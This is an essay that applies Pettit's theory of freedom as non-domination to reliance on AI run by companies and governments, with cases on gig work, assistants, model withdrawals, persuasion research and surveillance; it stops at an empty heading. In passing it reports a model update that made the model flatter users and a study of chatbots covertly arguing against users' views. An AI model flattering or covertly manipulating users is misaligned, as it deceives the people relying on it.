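# Freedom as non-domination and dependence on AI controlled by others

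## What republican freedom is

Republican freedom, or freedom as non-domination, is a conception of political liberty on which people are free when nobody else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. People subject to such power are dominated, whether or not its holder ever uses it. The name refers to a tradition dating back to the Roman republic, not to the American party. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, and the British historian Quentin Skinner revived the tradition in the 1990s, opposing the view then common among liberals that people are free as long as others don't interfere with them. People who hold the two views agree about most prisons and threats, but they disagree about whether unused power makes those subject to it unfree. This disagreement bears on artificial intelligence because people, firms and governments now do much of their daily work through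 AI systems that other companies or states own. The owners mostly don't interfere with their users, but they could alter, restrict or withdraw the systems.

### The kind master

The standard example is a Roman slave with a kind master. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Pettit makes the master gullible as well as gentle, so the slave can get almost anything past him. Such a slave might go where he likes and say what he likes his whole life.

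Isaiah Berlin's essay *Two Concepts of Liberty* uses "negative liberty" to mean the absence of interference by other people. On that account, a slave is free as long as his master chooses not to interfere with him. Republicans reply that he is just as much a slave as before, because he can act only with his master's permission.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the disagreement with an image borrowed from Berlin. Berlin thought of a choice as a set of doors, all of which must be open for the choice to be free, including those the person does not want to go through. This condition avoids a problem with Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century view that an obstacle takes away freedom only when it blocks what a person wants to do, which implies that a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit accepts Berlin's condition but adds that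 open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion. People may walk through without hindrance, but whether they can is still up to the doorkeeper. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's position standby control. On the republican view, a slave with a mild master is unfree for the same reason.

The philosophers Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this last step. According to Moen's summary, they hold that no one is unfree merely because someone else has power.

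### From Roman law to Pettit

For the Roman jurists and historians, a slave was unfree because he was not *sui iuris*, within his own power. Skinner traced this idea from Rome to seventeenth-century England in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998). His *Liberty as Independence* (2025) continues the history to the late eighteenth century, when the idea lost ground to the rival view that liberty is the absence of restraint. The American colonists still relied on the older idea. As Pettit told Mounk, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in the 1760s, it also declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, and the colonists objected to the declaration even without the tax. According to Skinner's account, which Cécile Laborde (2025) reviews in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, the older idea fell out of favour because it was too useful to radicals. If subjection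 to another's will is the evil, then colonial rule, slavery and the legal power of husbands over wives are all open to attack.

The theory's link to Rome is looser than this makes it sound. Valentina Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome*, points out that *arbitrium*, the root of "arbitrary", usually meant a decision or judgement in writers such as Cicero and Livy. A Roman judge had to apply a fixed formula, while an arbiter decided by fairness and good faith and was restrained by his own character. The sense of unrestrained whim became prominent only in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Arena also notes that a grown son under his father's power had a position close to a slave's in private law but could hold the highest public office. In one story the elder Fabius Maximus, riding up to meet his son the consul, dismounts when the son's attendant orders him to, and praises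 the son for insisting on it. So outside checks on power and freedom within the household, which both matter a great deal to modern republicans, owe less to Rome than the vocabulary suggests. This is no objection to either idea, but it means that the case for the theory has to rest on examples like the kind master and on how well it handles new ones.

Pettit turned the history into a theory, which he named and defined as freedom as non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997) and reworked in *On the People's Terms* (2012) and *Just Freedom* (2014). He first held that for a power not to be arbitrary, its holder must track the interests of the people subject to it. He later required that those people control the power. This is more demanding, since a wise despot might track everyone's interests without being under their control.

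### The definition, part by part

Erin Kelly restates the 1997 definition of domination in her *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018). One party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other could otherwise make. Pettit gives the most recent account of what each part means in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University colloquium that September.

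Interference covers more than force. People interfere in a choice when they remove an option, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Running over somebody's bicycle removes the option of riding it, slashing the tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents it. Penalties count as replacement, because speaking freely and speaking subject to a fine are different options. Offering a reward isn't interference if the person can refuse it, because the offer only adds an option. Misrepresentation includes manipulation as well as lies.

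For Pettit, the capacity to interfere must belong to someone now; it is not enough that an agent with that capacity might one day come along. Strangers who could in principle gang up on a passer-by do not dominate him, but hostile racists in a café do dominate a customer who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him in ordering the customer out. Their knowledge matters because, on Pettit's account, people who are unaware that they have the means to interfere do not yet have the power to do so. The victim does not need to know about the power. Someone who learns years later that a neighbour had them at his mercy can rightly conclude that they were less free at the time than they thought.

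The word "arbitrary" causes the most confusion. Pettit calls a power arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, or nearly so, because nobody can effectively check it. Readers have often taken him to mean power that someone might use wrongly, since in ordinary speech an arbitrary decision is a bad or groundless one. By Pettit's definition, a master who decides every question justly still has arbitrary power. It also follows that the check must come from outside the master. In 2012 Pettit allowed one exception, for an inner restraint that disables a person as a deep neurosis might. Good character, which the Romans looked for in an arbiter, doesn't qualify, so the slave of a good master is still dominated.

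The last element is the set of choices that matter. Nearly everyone has unchecked power over some choice of another person's, such as whether they may sit at a particular table, and a theory that treated every such case as a grave wrong would be useless. Pettit therefore ties the serious complaint to the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their own society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, acquiring material resources and making contracts. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at once, which rules out a right to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. They must also keep their appeal when many people exercise them together. A right to address a meeting whenever one wishes fails this test, because few would enjoy it if everyone in the room used it. The list changes with culture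 and technology. A Roman citizen needed different things from a citizen today, and the theory allows a choice that was a luxury twenty years ago to become one that people can hardly do without.

### How much is too much

Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit lists several ways it can vary. The person with the power may find it easy to interfere or be reluctant to, and may or may not use the power. The power may rest on a lasting advantage, like an employer's, or on momentary luck, like a mugger's. It may allow its holder to remove an option or only to impose a small penalty, and using it may carry some risk for the holder or none.

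Pettit asks whether a person has the standing of a free person among others, since adding all this up across every choice in a life would be hopeless. That standing requires that enough choices be safe (breadth) and that they be safe enough (depth). By his "eyeball test", people have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without a reason that comes from the other's power to interfere. Because the test concerns good reason for fear rather than fear itself, a timid person who trembles before an equal still passes it, and a slave fails it even if he is defiant and fears nobody.

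The standard requires much less than total protection. Trivial penalties do not matter, and Pettit allows that social norms, or a rich man's fear of what his neighbours would think, can sometimes protect people as a law would. People also need not be equally wealthy. One person may travel by private plane and another by bus, provided that both can travel without asking anyone's permission.

The test also picks up differences that a list of ranks and privileges would miss. Mounk recalls that the fellows at Cambridge dined at a raised table and walked on lawns closed to students, yet they pressed him, at eighteen, to tell them where they were wrong. In a German theatre where everyone was on familiar terms, he did not dare to disagree with the director about football. Culture explains part of the difference, and Pettit agrees that law cannot do everything. But the anecdote suggests that outward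 signs are an unreliable guide to domination, since formal privileges can coexist with open disagreement, and a powerful person can be relaxed and friendly without giving up any power.

### The employer who does not fire

In Pettit's example, an employer has the power to dismiss a worker for speaking out, whether for the government or against it. During an election, the worker says what she thinks, and the employer does nothing.

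On Berlin's account, her freedom of speech is intact because no one interfered. For Pettit, the employer still has power over her speech. It is an agent that knows it can dismiss her, which would replace the option of speaking with the much worse option of speaking and losing her job. If the law lets employers fire at will, no one can make this one give a reason or reverse its decision. Everyone also counts political speech as a basic liberty. She spoke because the employer was willing to let her, and next year it may not be. Pettit calls what she had latitude, which he contrasts with liberty.

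Pettit told Mounk that leaving a job is so hard, with another to find and a dismissal on one's record, that an American manager can be overbearing without much fear of losing staff. He added that this domination is far less wide and deep than a slave owner's. His remedies change the worker's position rather than rely on a better-natured employer: a rule that employers must show cause and follow a procedure to dismiss someone, limits on contracts that bar departing workers from joining a competitor, and a secure right to form a union.

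Pettit said in the same conversation that when he came to teach in America, he was shocked at his power over his students' grades. He used to tell them that they could take any complaint to an independent examiner. By his own theory, though, this helped them only to the extent that they could hold him to it, because a safeguard that the powerful party can withdraw at will still depends on that party's goodwill. The same reasoning applies to any organisation that points to its own voluntary policies as proof that it cannot abuse its position.

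### Why law need not dominate

The remedies just listed all rely on the state, which constantly interferes with people by taxing, fining and imprisoning them. Republicans have long distinguished private domination, by other people or by bodies such as firms and churches, from public domination by the state. Pettit adopted the Latin terms *dominium* for the first and *imperium* for the second. A state strong enough to end private domination is also strong enough to dominate people itself.

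Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, concluded that every coercive law takes away some liberty, even when its benefits outweigh the loss. Republicans deny this because, on their definition, a hindrance reduces a person's freedom only when it is not subject to that person's will. Someone who gives a friend her phone for the afternoon, with instructions to return it only if she asks twice, has put an obstacle in her own way and is under nobody's power, because the friend interferes on her terms. If the people who live under a law control it in a similar way, the law interferes with them without dominating them.

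No citizen controls the state as the woman controls her friend. Each citizen has one share of control among millions and will often be on the losing side. Pettit answers this difficulty by asking what would make a state's power arbitrary. First, the state could keep people within its borders against their will. A right to leave guards against this. Second, it could single out individuals, treating like cases differently. Independent courts and laws in general terms guard against that. Third, it could choose whatever general laws it pleases, regardless of what citizens think. The safeguards here are elections and contestation, which means challenging a decision before a body that can change it. Pettit adds pressure through the press and street protests.

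A second test, about luck, measures whether the decision-making system is good enough. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind someone's house. The system passes if the householder has reason to think that this was just tough luck, and that the decision need not have come from officials who were hostile or indifferent to people like her. She may still hate the prison and campaign against it, but she should not have to suspect that the system is rigged.

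Even when everyone shares control equally, a majority may still dominate the rest. Laborde complains that the older republicans focused on the single master and never properly explained how citizens could escape the arbitrary will of a democratic majority. Pettit proposes entrenched rights and constitutional rules that no faction can rewrite alone, partly in reply to this problem. He sketches these institutions to show that the idea is coherent, and does not claim that existing democracies meet the standard. The principle still distinguishes two cases that look alike from the outside. A regulator interferes without dominating when it orders a company to change a product, if the order can be appealed and rests on a statute the public can amend. An official who can force the same change with a telephone call dominates the company even if he never uses that power.

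### Dependence is not yet domination

Skinner calls his subject liberty as independence. Pettit prefers the old-fashioned word "independency", meaning independence of another's will, because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency, and nobody is self-sufficient. Discussions of technology can easily confuse the two. Here, to depend on something is to rely on it when one could give it up only with serious loss. Everyone depends on many things in this way, and most of them don't reduce anyone's freedom.

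A patient depends on her surgeon, but that does not mean he dominates her, since he may not operate without her consent and he answers to a court and a licensing body if he harms her. A household that depends on the power grid is likewise under little domination if the operator must supply anyone who pays the published price and a regulator will hear complaints. If the manager were free to cut off any customer he disliked, he would dominate the household, even though its wires, bills and degree of reliance would be unchanged. A storm that brings down the line also leaves the household dark, but it does not dominate anyone because it has no will. It takes away the household's capacity to do things, which is a serious loss but a different one.

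Laborde thinks republican writers often treated personal dependence as shameful when they should have attacked lopsided and arbitrary power. The independent male citizen they praised depended on the women who raised, fed and looked after him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related feminist objection to Pettit, that his theory seems to make every carer a tyrant, because anyone who nurses a helpless person could also hurt them. Pettit accepts that even loving parents would dominate their children if there were no law. The objection loses most of its force where law and neighbours would punish abuse, because carers then can't treat people however they like. It keeps some force because much of what happens in a sickroom goes unseen.

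A person can also be dominated without being dependent. On Pettit's view, a mugger dominates his victim for a few minutes, though the victim does not rely on him for anything. Still, dependence very often makes people vulnerable to domination. People who lack money, skills or health have to take the terms they can get, including terms that put them in someone else's power. Pettit's example in 2026 was a new technology that makes hard-earned skills worthless. The technology itself does not dominate anyone, and nobody need have intended the harm. But he holds that the state should provide for those who lose by it, partly so that others cannot use their plight to extract contracts that would expose them to domination.

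### Four questions to ask about reliance on AI

Heavy reliance on an AI system therefore does not by itself show domination. A case counts as the domination of a person in Pettit's sense only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Is there an agent? Pettit's dominators are individuals or organised bodies, such as firms and states, that know what they are able to do. A company that runs an AI service qualifies without difficulty. Whether an AI system could qualify on its own account, and whether people can suffer domination with no agent behind it, are matters of dispute.

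2. Can the agent interfere? It might close an account, attach a penalty to some use, or tune a system's answers so that users get a false picture of their options. A developer whose model people already run as copies on their own machines may have lost the means to do any of this to them, however much they rely on what it made.

3. Is the power uncontrolled? The things to look for are courts, regulators, enforceable contracts, a say in the decision, and perhaps an acceptable alternative to move to. A published policy that the company can rewrite next week is worth about as much as the kind master's word.

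4. Does the power reach basic liberties? A firm that can withdraw a picture-editing tool on a whim has unchecked power over a choice that few people need. If the same firm also controls the only practical route by which someone can apply for work, that person has good reason to be careful what they say about it.

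## The view that firms which own AI dominate those who rely on it

The most direct republican account of reliance on AI treats the software as a tool and the company that runs it as the master. Unlike a shop that sells a hammer, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers keeps control of it while customers use it, because the company handles every request and answer. The company can change the model overnight, for everybody or for one customer. It can also withdraw the model, raise the price, or steer what the model tells people in ways customers may be unable to notice. Most companies have good commercial reasons not to abuse this position, but slave owners also had financial reasons not to harm their slaves. For a republican, the test is whether the people who rely on the company could stop it if it decided to abuse its position.

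On this view, a firm dominates its users if it knows what it can do, they cannot check it, and the activities involved matter enough to make the lack of a check serious. This holds even if the firm isn't wicked and its AI has no aims of its own. The view therefore fits Pettit's definition of domination easily. The harder questions are how much companies can actually do to people and how much of that counts as interference.

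### From profiling to public services

Eike Gräf made an early version of the case in *When Automated Profiling Threatens Our Freedom* (2017). Companies build profiles of people and use them to decide which adverts, prices or offers each person sees. On a republican reading, this raises a question of power as well as privacy. A firm with a profile can shape someone's options without their knowledge, and it has that power even when it isn't using the profile. According to the legal scholar John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, Hoye and Monaghan had complained that theories of freedom focused too much on the state to explain what was wrong with digital surveillance.

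Danaher (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* that such software can threaten people's freedom even though most of the choices it affects are small. He draws on Tom O'Shea, a philosopher who writes about disability. Someone who lives in an institution may depend on the staff's goodwill for when she gets up, eats, washes and goes out. Each decision is too minor to take to a tribunal, but together they govern her life. O'Shea calls this micro-domination. Danaher adds that each instance must be genuine domination, with someone able to step in if the person fails to conform, and that the instances must together pose a serious threat to freedom. He thinks the apps that wake him, plan his route, choose his news and remind him to go running form a system of micro-domination.

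Danaher's main evidence is an experiment by Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. By her figures, a pregnant woman's data was worth about $1.50 to marketers, compared with 10 cents for an average person's. She avoided using credit cards for anything to do with the baby, asked her relatives not to mention the pregnancy on social media, and unfriended an uncle who mentioned it in a private message. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair on Amazon, a notice warned that the shop had to report excessive purchases to the authorities. Danaher compares Vertesi to a slave with a kind master, who has no trouble as long as he obeys.

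The story is better evidence that hiding from marketers is hard than that Vertesi had a master. No marketer punished her for anything, and the shop's duty to report had nothing to do with her pregnancy. Some of Danaher's other examples seem to fail his own first condition, since he can ignore a reminder to go running. The idea is more convincing where one company controls many small choices and can attach a consequence to each. Orlando Lazar, in *Micro-domination*, explains why the usual republican safeguards miss such cases. A theory that counts only gravely harmful powers leaves them all out, and a complaints procedure is of little use to people who think each decision too trivial to complain about.

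Gig work fits this description. Uber and the food delivery company Deliveroo treat their drivers and riders as independent contractors who can log on when they like, which workers value. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue that the apps have nonetheless enlarged three powers that managers always had: to control what workers know, to decide who does which task, and to reward or punish them. Uber drivers in one study could see a passenger's rating but not the destination when they decided whether to take a trip. The apps also change pay rates from moment to moment, which alters the value of a worker's options. Drivers whose average rating fell below 4.7 said they feared losing their work, and some workers lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision. The software can watch far more people than a human supervisor can,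 and workers cannot bargain with it as they sometimes can with a supervisor.

Muldoon and Raekstad say that the owners and managers are the bosses, not the algorithm, because they chose to install the system and they keep it running. Danaher had considered the same point as an objection to the phrase "algorithmic domination". He partly accepted it, but replied that a master's tools determine how far his power reaches. Without an algorithm, a company with a few hundred managers could never have set each driver's pay minute by minute.

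In *Digital Domination*, Uğur Aytac extends the argument from work to political speech. Aytac classifies domination as private or public by the choices it affects, whereas Pettit classifies it by who holds the power. A husband who controls his wife's life at home dominates her as a wife. If he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen too. Social media companies are private, but they decide which political speech stays up and who sees it, so Aytac calls their power "quasi-public domination". In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston nonprofit, after it posted in support of Black Lives Matter. Aytac's objection applies even if a company's moderators judge such cases correctly, since citizens shouldn't need their goodwill to challenge the powerful. Aytac also finds the Oversight Board, which can reverse Facebook's content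 decisions, inadequate because it still depends on the goodwill of the company's executives.

One objection is that these platforms gave ordinary people a voice they had never had. Danaher's later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020), also accepts that government by algorithm can free people as well as enslave them. Aytac answers that a loan gives a borrower more options, but her creditor may then use the debt to push her around. The same answer applies to the claim that AI has made its users more capable.

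Aytac also argues, less convincingly, that ranking algorithms dominate citizens by making reasoned debate harder and angry exchanges easier. Aytac concedes that the evidence on echo chambers is mixed and that the effect may be limited to some users. Ranking posts this way may also not count as interference. Pettit wrote in 1996 that interference must be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and a company that wants people to keep scrolling may not be attempting that.

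Hamilton (2025), in an article also called *Digital Domination*, presents advertising and social media algorithms as an early sign of what AI in general will do to republican freedom. One example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because adverts on the couple's other devices might give the surprise away. Nobody has interfered with him, but he is adjusting his behaviour to what the advertisers might do. Hamilton admits that little is at stake here, but more is at stake in the case of Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor until OpenAI blocked his access. Hamilton allows that the decision may well have been sensible, but a private company made it, and it removed a potential candidate from an election.

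Hamilton also accepts that the argument applies to television and newspapers, which have long been able to shape what people think. This is a large concession, because an argument that applies to every influential medium does not explain what is special about AI. Two differences between AI and these older media seem important. Institutions now use AI to make decisions about people who never chose to deal with it, and AI assistants act for their users as well as informing them.

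In her Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) examines decisions made by institutions. She argues that people can get by without Facebook, but not without the hospitals, banks, courts and benefit offices that increasingly use AI to sort their cases. She identifies three ways in which the developers of these systems dominate the people affected. First, developers make decisions about a system, and others have to live with those decisions. Second, the technology is opaque, so it may be impossible to say why it produced a result or who should answer for it. Third, the surrounding law and economy strengthen developers and leave everyone else with few ways to challenge them.

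Maas's main example is a bank that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. The system compares each applicant with earlier ones, so if the bank turned down most people from a certain postcode, it may learn to reject the next person who lives there. Maas analyses the relationship using Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of power. On this theory, one party depends on another when it needs something that only the other can do, and this dependence gives the other power over it. The applicant needs an approval that only the bank can give. The bank's power becomes domination to the extent that the applicant can't hold anyone accountable for how the bank uses it. Maas adds that the domination is weaker if other banks will lend, if the applicant only wants some spare cash, or if the bank makes a named person responsible for the system's output.

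Banks could refuse loans on a hunch long before they had computers, so the software mainly makes a refusal harder to contest. Identifying the dominator is also a problem. Maas counts managers, programmers, outside experts and the bank itself among those who shape the system, and says that together they exercise power. But a dominator in Pettit's sense has to be an agent that knows what it can do. The bank is such an agent, but a loose collection of everyone who contributed to its software is not. Maas eventually traces the problem to an economic order that lets companies release new technology first and leaves society to regulate it later, with ChatGPT as her example. This would explain why so many firms have unchecked power at the same time, and it is compatible with the claim that each of them has it.

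### An assistant for mail, jobs and health

The AI assistant is a harder case than the bank, because the user chose it and it works for her. Suppose a bookkeeper has lost her job and has handed much of her daily business to an assistant run by one company. It reads her mail and sends replies, finds vacancies and fills in the applications, and answers her questions about a heart condition. The company is clearly an agent. Whether it dominates her depends on what it can do to her, who can check it, and which of her liberties are involved.

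The firm could close her account. She would lose her correspondence and any applications in progress, and she might miss an invitation to an interview. This removes options and affects her freedom to communicate with other people and to find work. If she used the assistant only to sort holiday photographs, losing the account would just be a nuisance.

The company could leave her account open but change what the assistant will do. The assistant might stop discussing drug doses, which would make it harder for her to manage her own health, or refuse to draft a complaint about one of the company's business partners, which would make it harder for her to speak up. A republican can agree that a general rule against advising on doses may be wise. But the user is still subject to the company's discretion if nobody outside the company can review the rule.

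Raising the price is less clearly interference, since shops do it all the time, and an increase announced to all customers some months ahead would be ordinary. But the company has read her mail, so it could raise the price for her alone in the week when it knows she has three interviews. That would be close to penalizing her for looking for work, and so close to interference.

Finally, the company could steer the assistant's answers. It could put vacancies at firms that pay it ahead of better ones, leave a vacancy out, or have the assistant describe an advertiser's treatment as the usual choice for her condition. This misrepresentation would affect both her choice of work and her control over her medical care, and she would choose without knowing that she had been misled. Of all the company's powers, this is the hardest for her to contest, because she would first have to find out about it,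 and it may also carry the least risk for the company.

A defender of the company could reply that most of this isn't interference. When the company closes or changes its service, it only stops helping her, which leaves her where she was before she signed up. Maas would reject this, because she counts failing to provide someone with the means to reach a goal, when one could have done so, as interference. That seems too broad, since every shop that decides not to stock something would then be a dominator.

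Pettit's narrower answer, which Aytac quotes, is that if one person depends on another for the resources needed to choose an option, the other has a power of uncontrolled interference in that choice. Closing the bookkeeper's account would also not return her to the position she was in before she had it. Employers are writing to an address that the assistant manages, and she may have let other ways of looking for work lapse because this one was better. Closing the account now takes away something she has, even though the company gave it to her.

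She has some protection, since in many countries the law would punish the company for defrauding her or selling her medical details, and her contract may give her some rights. She may also be able to move to a competitor, although how much that helps is a separate question. There is generally much less law on how an assistant should rank vacancies or which requests it should refuse. So the company dominates her more in some matters than in others. It has the most unchecked power over what the assistant tells her and will do for her, less over her private records, and probably least over a price that it has to charge everyone.

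### Notice and appeal in practice

Companies have already used some of these powers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. The press had reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity through other suppliers. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

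Kaplan's reason was an ordinary commercial one, and not necessarily a bad one. But Windsurf's access still depended on what Anthropic thought of its prospective owner, and no outside body had to approve the decision. The case is a limited example of domination, because being able to buy a particular model at a particular price is not a basic liberty, and programmers who wanted Claude could still get it elsewhere. It does show that such power can affect people outside the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, since some of Windsurf's customers lost a tool they used for work. Anyone who uses a product built on another company's model is exposed to the decisions of both companies.

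OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o affected individuals more directly. Many people had grown attached to the model, and some treated it as a friend. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if it ever retired the model. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model anyway.

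The users influenced OpenAI in August but did not control it. OpenAI listened because it chose to, and it later decided for itself whether two weeks was plenty of notice. Users had no one else to appeal to within the service. It is less clear that the company was interfering with a basic liberty. Freedom of association protects people's relationships with one another, and extending it to a relationship with a product would take a further argument. Losing GPT-4o may have hurt some people badly without making them less free in the sense that most concerns republicans. People who had built their work around the model have a more familiar complaint, similar to the bookkeeper's.

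OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o while people were using it. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had not intended this effect, so on Pettit's account it was not exercising power over anyone. But after April OpenAI knew that one update could change how ChatGPT treated a very large number of people at once, and it could make such a change deliberately.

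### How much a provider can steer opinion

The best evidence that AI can change what people believe through conversation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

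The AI models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. They also beat the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

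Much of the advantage came from the AI models writing more, an average of 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In the last experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

These participants had agreed to discuss politics with someone who was trying to convince them. But the user of an assistant is usually trying to get something else done, so a company that wanted to influence her would have to do it in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and followed them for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly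 argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

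People also seem able to protect themselves from persuasion when they know about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the superhuman persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. So a company that wants to change its users' politics needs their participation to do it effectively, because the covert method barely works.

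This weakens one part of the case against AI companies. An unused power can dominate people, but only if its holder actually has it. If two months of covert argument hardly changes what people think about an economic policy, a company that could order such a campaign has little power over that opinion. Hamilton notes research that casts doubt on whether social media algorithms radicalise people, but replies that their potential to influence society compromises freedom anyway. That reply would work if the companies had a proven power and were choosing not to use it, but not if the power itself is in doubt.

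A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if a company produced it among tens of millions of voters. The company would then have power over the result but almost none over any particular voter's opinion, which is closer to Aytac's quasi-public domination than to a master's power over a slave. It is unknown whether such a shift would last until polling day or survive opposing efforts by other companies and campaigns.

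The experiment also tested covert steering where it was likely to be difficult, because the participants already had a view on the policy and could hear about it from plenty of other sources. The bookkeeper has no prior view about which firms are hiring this week, and she may be relying on the assistant because she has no time to check. The company could keep her from applying for a job by leaving the vacancy off the list, without having to persuade her of anything.

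## The view that states gain arbitrary power through AI, over citizens and over other countries

A company that runs an AI assistant can mislead a job-seeker or close her account, but it can't tax her, search her home or imprison her. A state can, and it can also order the company to act on its behalf. Pettit holds that a state doesn't dominate people who control it through elections, general laws, independent courts and the right to challenge decisions. AI makes this control harder for citizens to achieve, because it can help officials get round those checks. It also gives some governments power over people abroad, who never had such checks on those governments.

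### Officials who need fewer people

Constitutions and courts restrain governments, but so does rulers' need for other people to carry out their orders. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have had to keep generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side, since these people could remove them. Ordinary people have also had some leverage, because governments needed their work, military service and cooperation. Both restraints could weaken if AI systems loyal to a leader did more of this work.

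Suppose a minister wants to punish the several thousand people who signed a petition against her. Her staff would have to identify them, search their tax returns and planning applications for irregularities, and write to each one. This might take hundreds of officials several months. Some officials would refuse, one might tell a newspaper, and the legislature would probably notice the cost. If an AI system did the reading and drafting, a dozen loyal people might be enough.

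The minister would gain unchecked power even though every formal check was still in place. Everyone who received a letter could still go to court, but each letter could cite a real irregularity and be lawful on its own, so the recipients could show persecution only if they found out about the list. The legislature's control over spending would also matter less. Paying for 500 inspectors limits how many people the government can inspect, and cheap inspection removes that limit.

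A government that replaces staff who might refuse orders with software, without adding a formal check, leaves its citizens more exposed to domination. The chance of refusal makes it risky to abuse power, and Pettit counts risk to the power holder among the things that make domination less severe. Such staff are an odd safeguard for a republican to defend, though, because citizens don't control them, and an official who can refuse an unjust order can also refuse a just one or bully people on his own account. Software that recorded every decision and treated like cases alike might reduce this petty domination, although automated public decisions raise a separate question about who is acting.

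Stead and Hobbs mostly describe what could happen, not what has happened. They also hold that concentrated power does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others. A republican would say that people lose freedom earlier, once the minister has the system and nobody can stop her from using it. People then have good reason to hesitate before signing a petition, even if she never draws up a list.

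### Records that nobody reads

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much American and British agencies were collecting about ordinary people. Bryce Newell (2014) and Andrew Roberts (2015) used republican theory to explain what is wrong with such surveillance even if nobody acts on the information. One reason is that information gives its holder a way to interfere. An official who knows about a woman's debts, illness or politics can use that knowledge to remove her options or make them worse. The other reason is that surveillance takes away her choice about whether to share the information, which is a loss even if the official can do nothing more to her.

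In the republican view, a file about someone can reduce her freedom even if nobody opens it, depending on who could open it and whether she could stop them. This is true even if she doesn't know the file exists, just as someone can be at a neighbour's mercy without realising it. If freedom is instead the absence of interference, a file that nobody opens seems harmless, or at worst a risk.

AI gives governments more power over citizens even if they collect no new data. Agencies have long gathered far more than their analysts could read, so a shortage of staff protected most of the people in their records. A model that can summarise anyone's messages, journeys and purchases on request removes that protection. Pettit thinks that agents have a power only when they know they have the means, so officials gain this power when they get the tool and understand what it can do, which may be long before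 they use it on a particular person.

Surveillance is less dangerous where officials have little discretion, because knowing about someone isn't in itself a power to interfere with them. An official who learns that a shopkeeper went to a protest can do little to her if protesting is legal and only a court can punish her. But most governments have many lesser powers, over licences, audits, visas and benefits, and a detailed file helps an official work out which of them would hurt her most.

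Republicans can accept some surveillance. Patrick Taylor Smith argued in 2020 that reducing domination may require some forms of surveillance, provided they are under control. For instance, if police could never listen to a trafficker's calls, his victims would be left in his power. Suitable controls might include a requirement that a judge approve each search beforehand, a record of searches that officials can't edit, notice afterwards to the person searched, and a court that can order the data deleted. AI makes it more important that these controls cover searches of records the government already holds, as well as the collection of new ones.

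### The order of 2 June 2026

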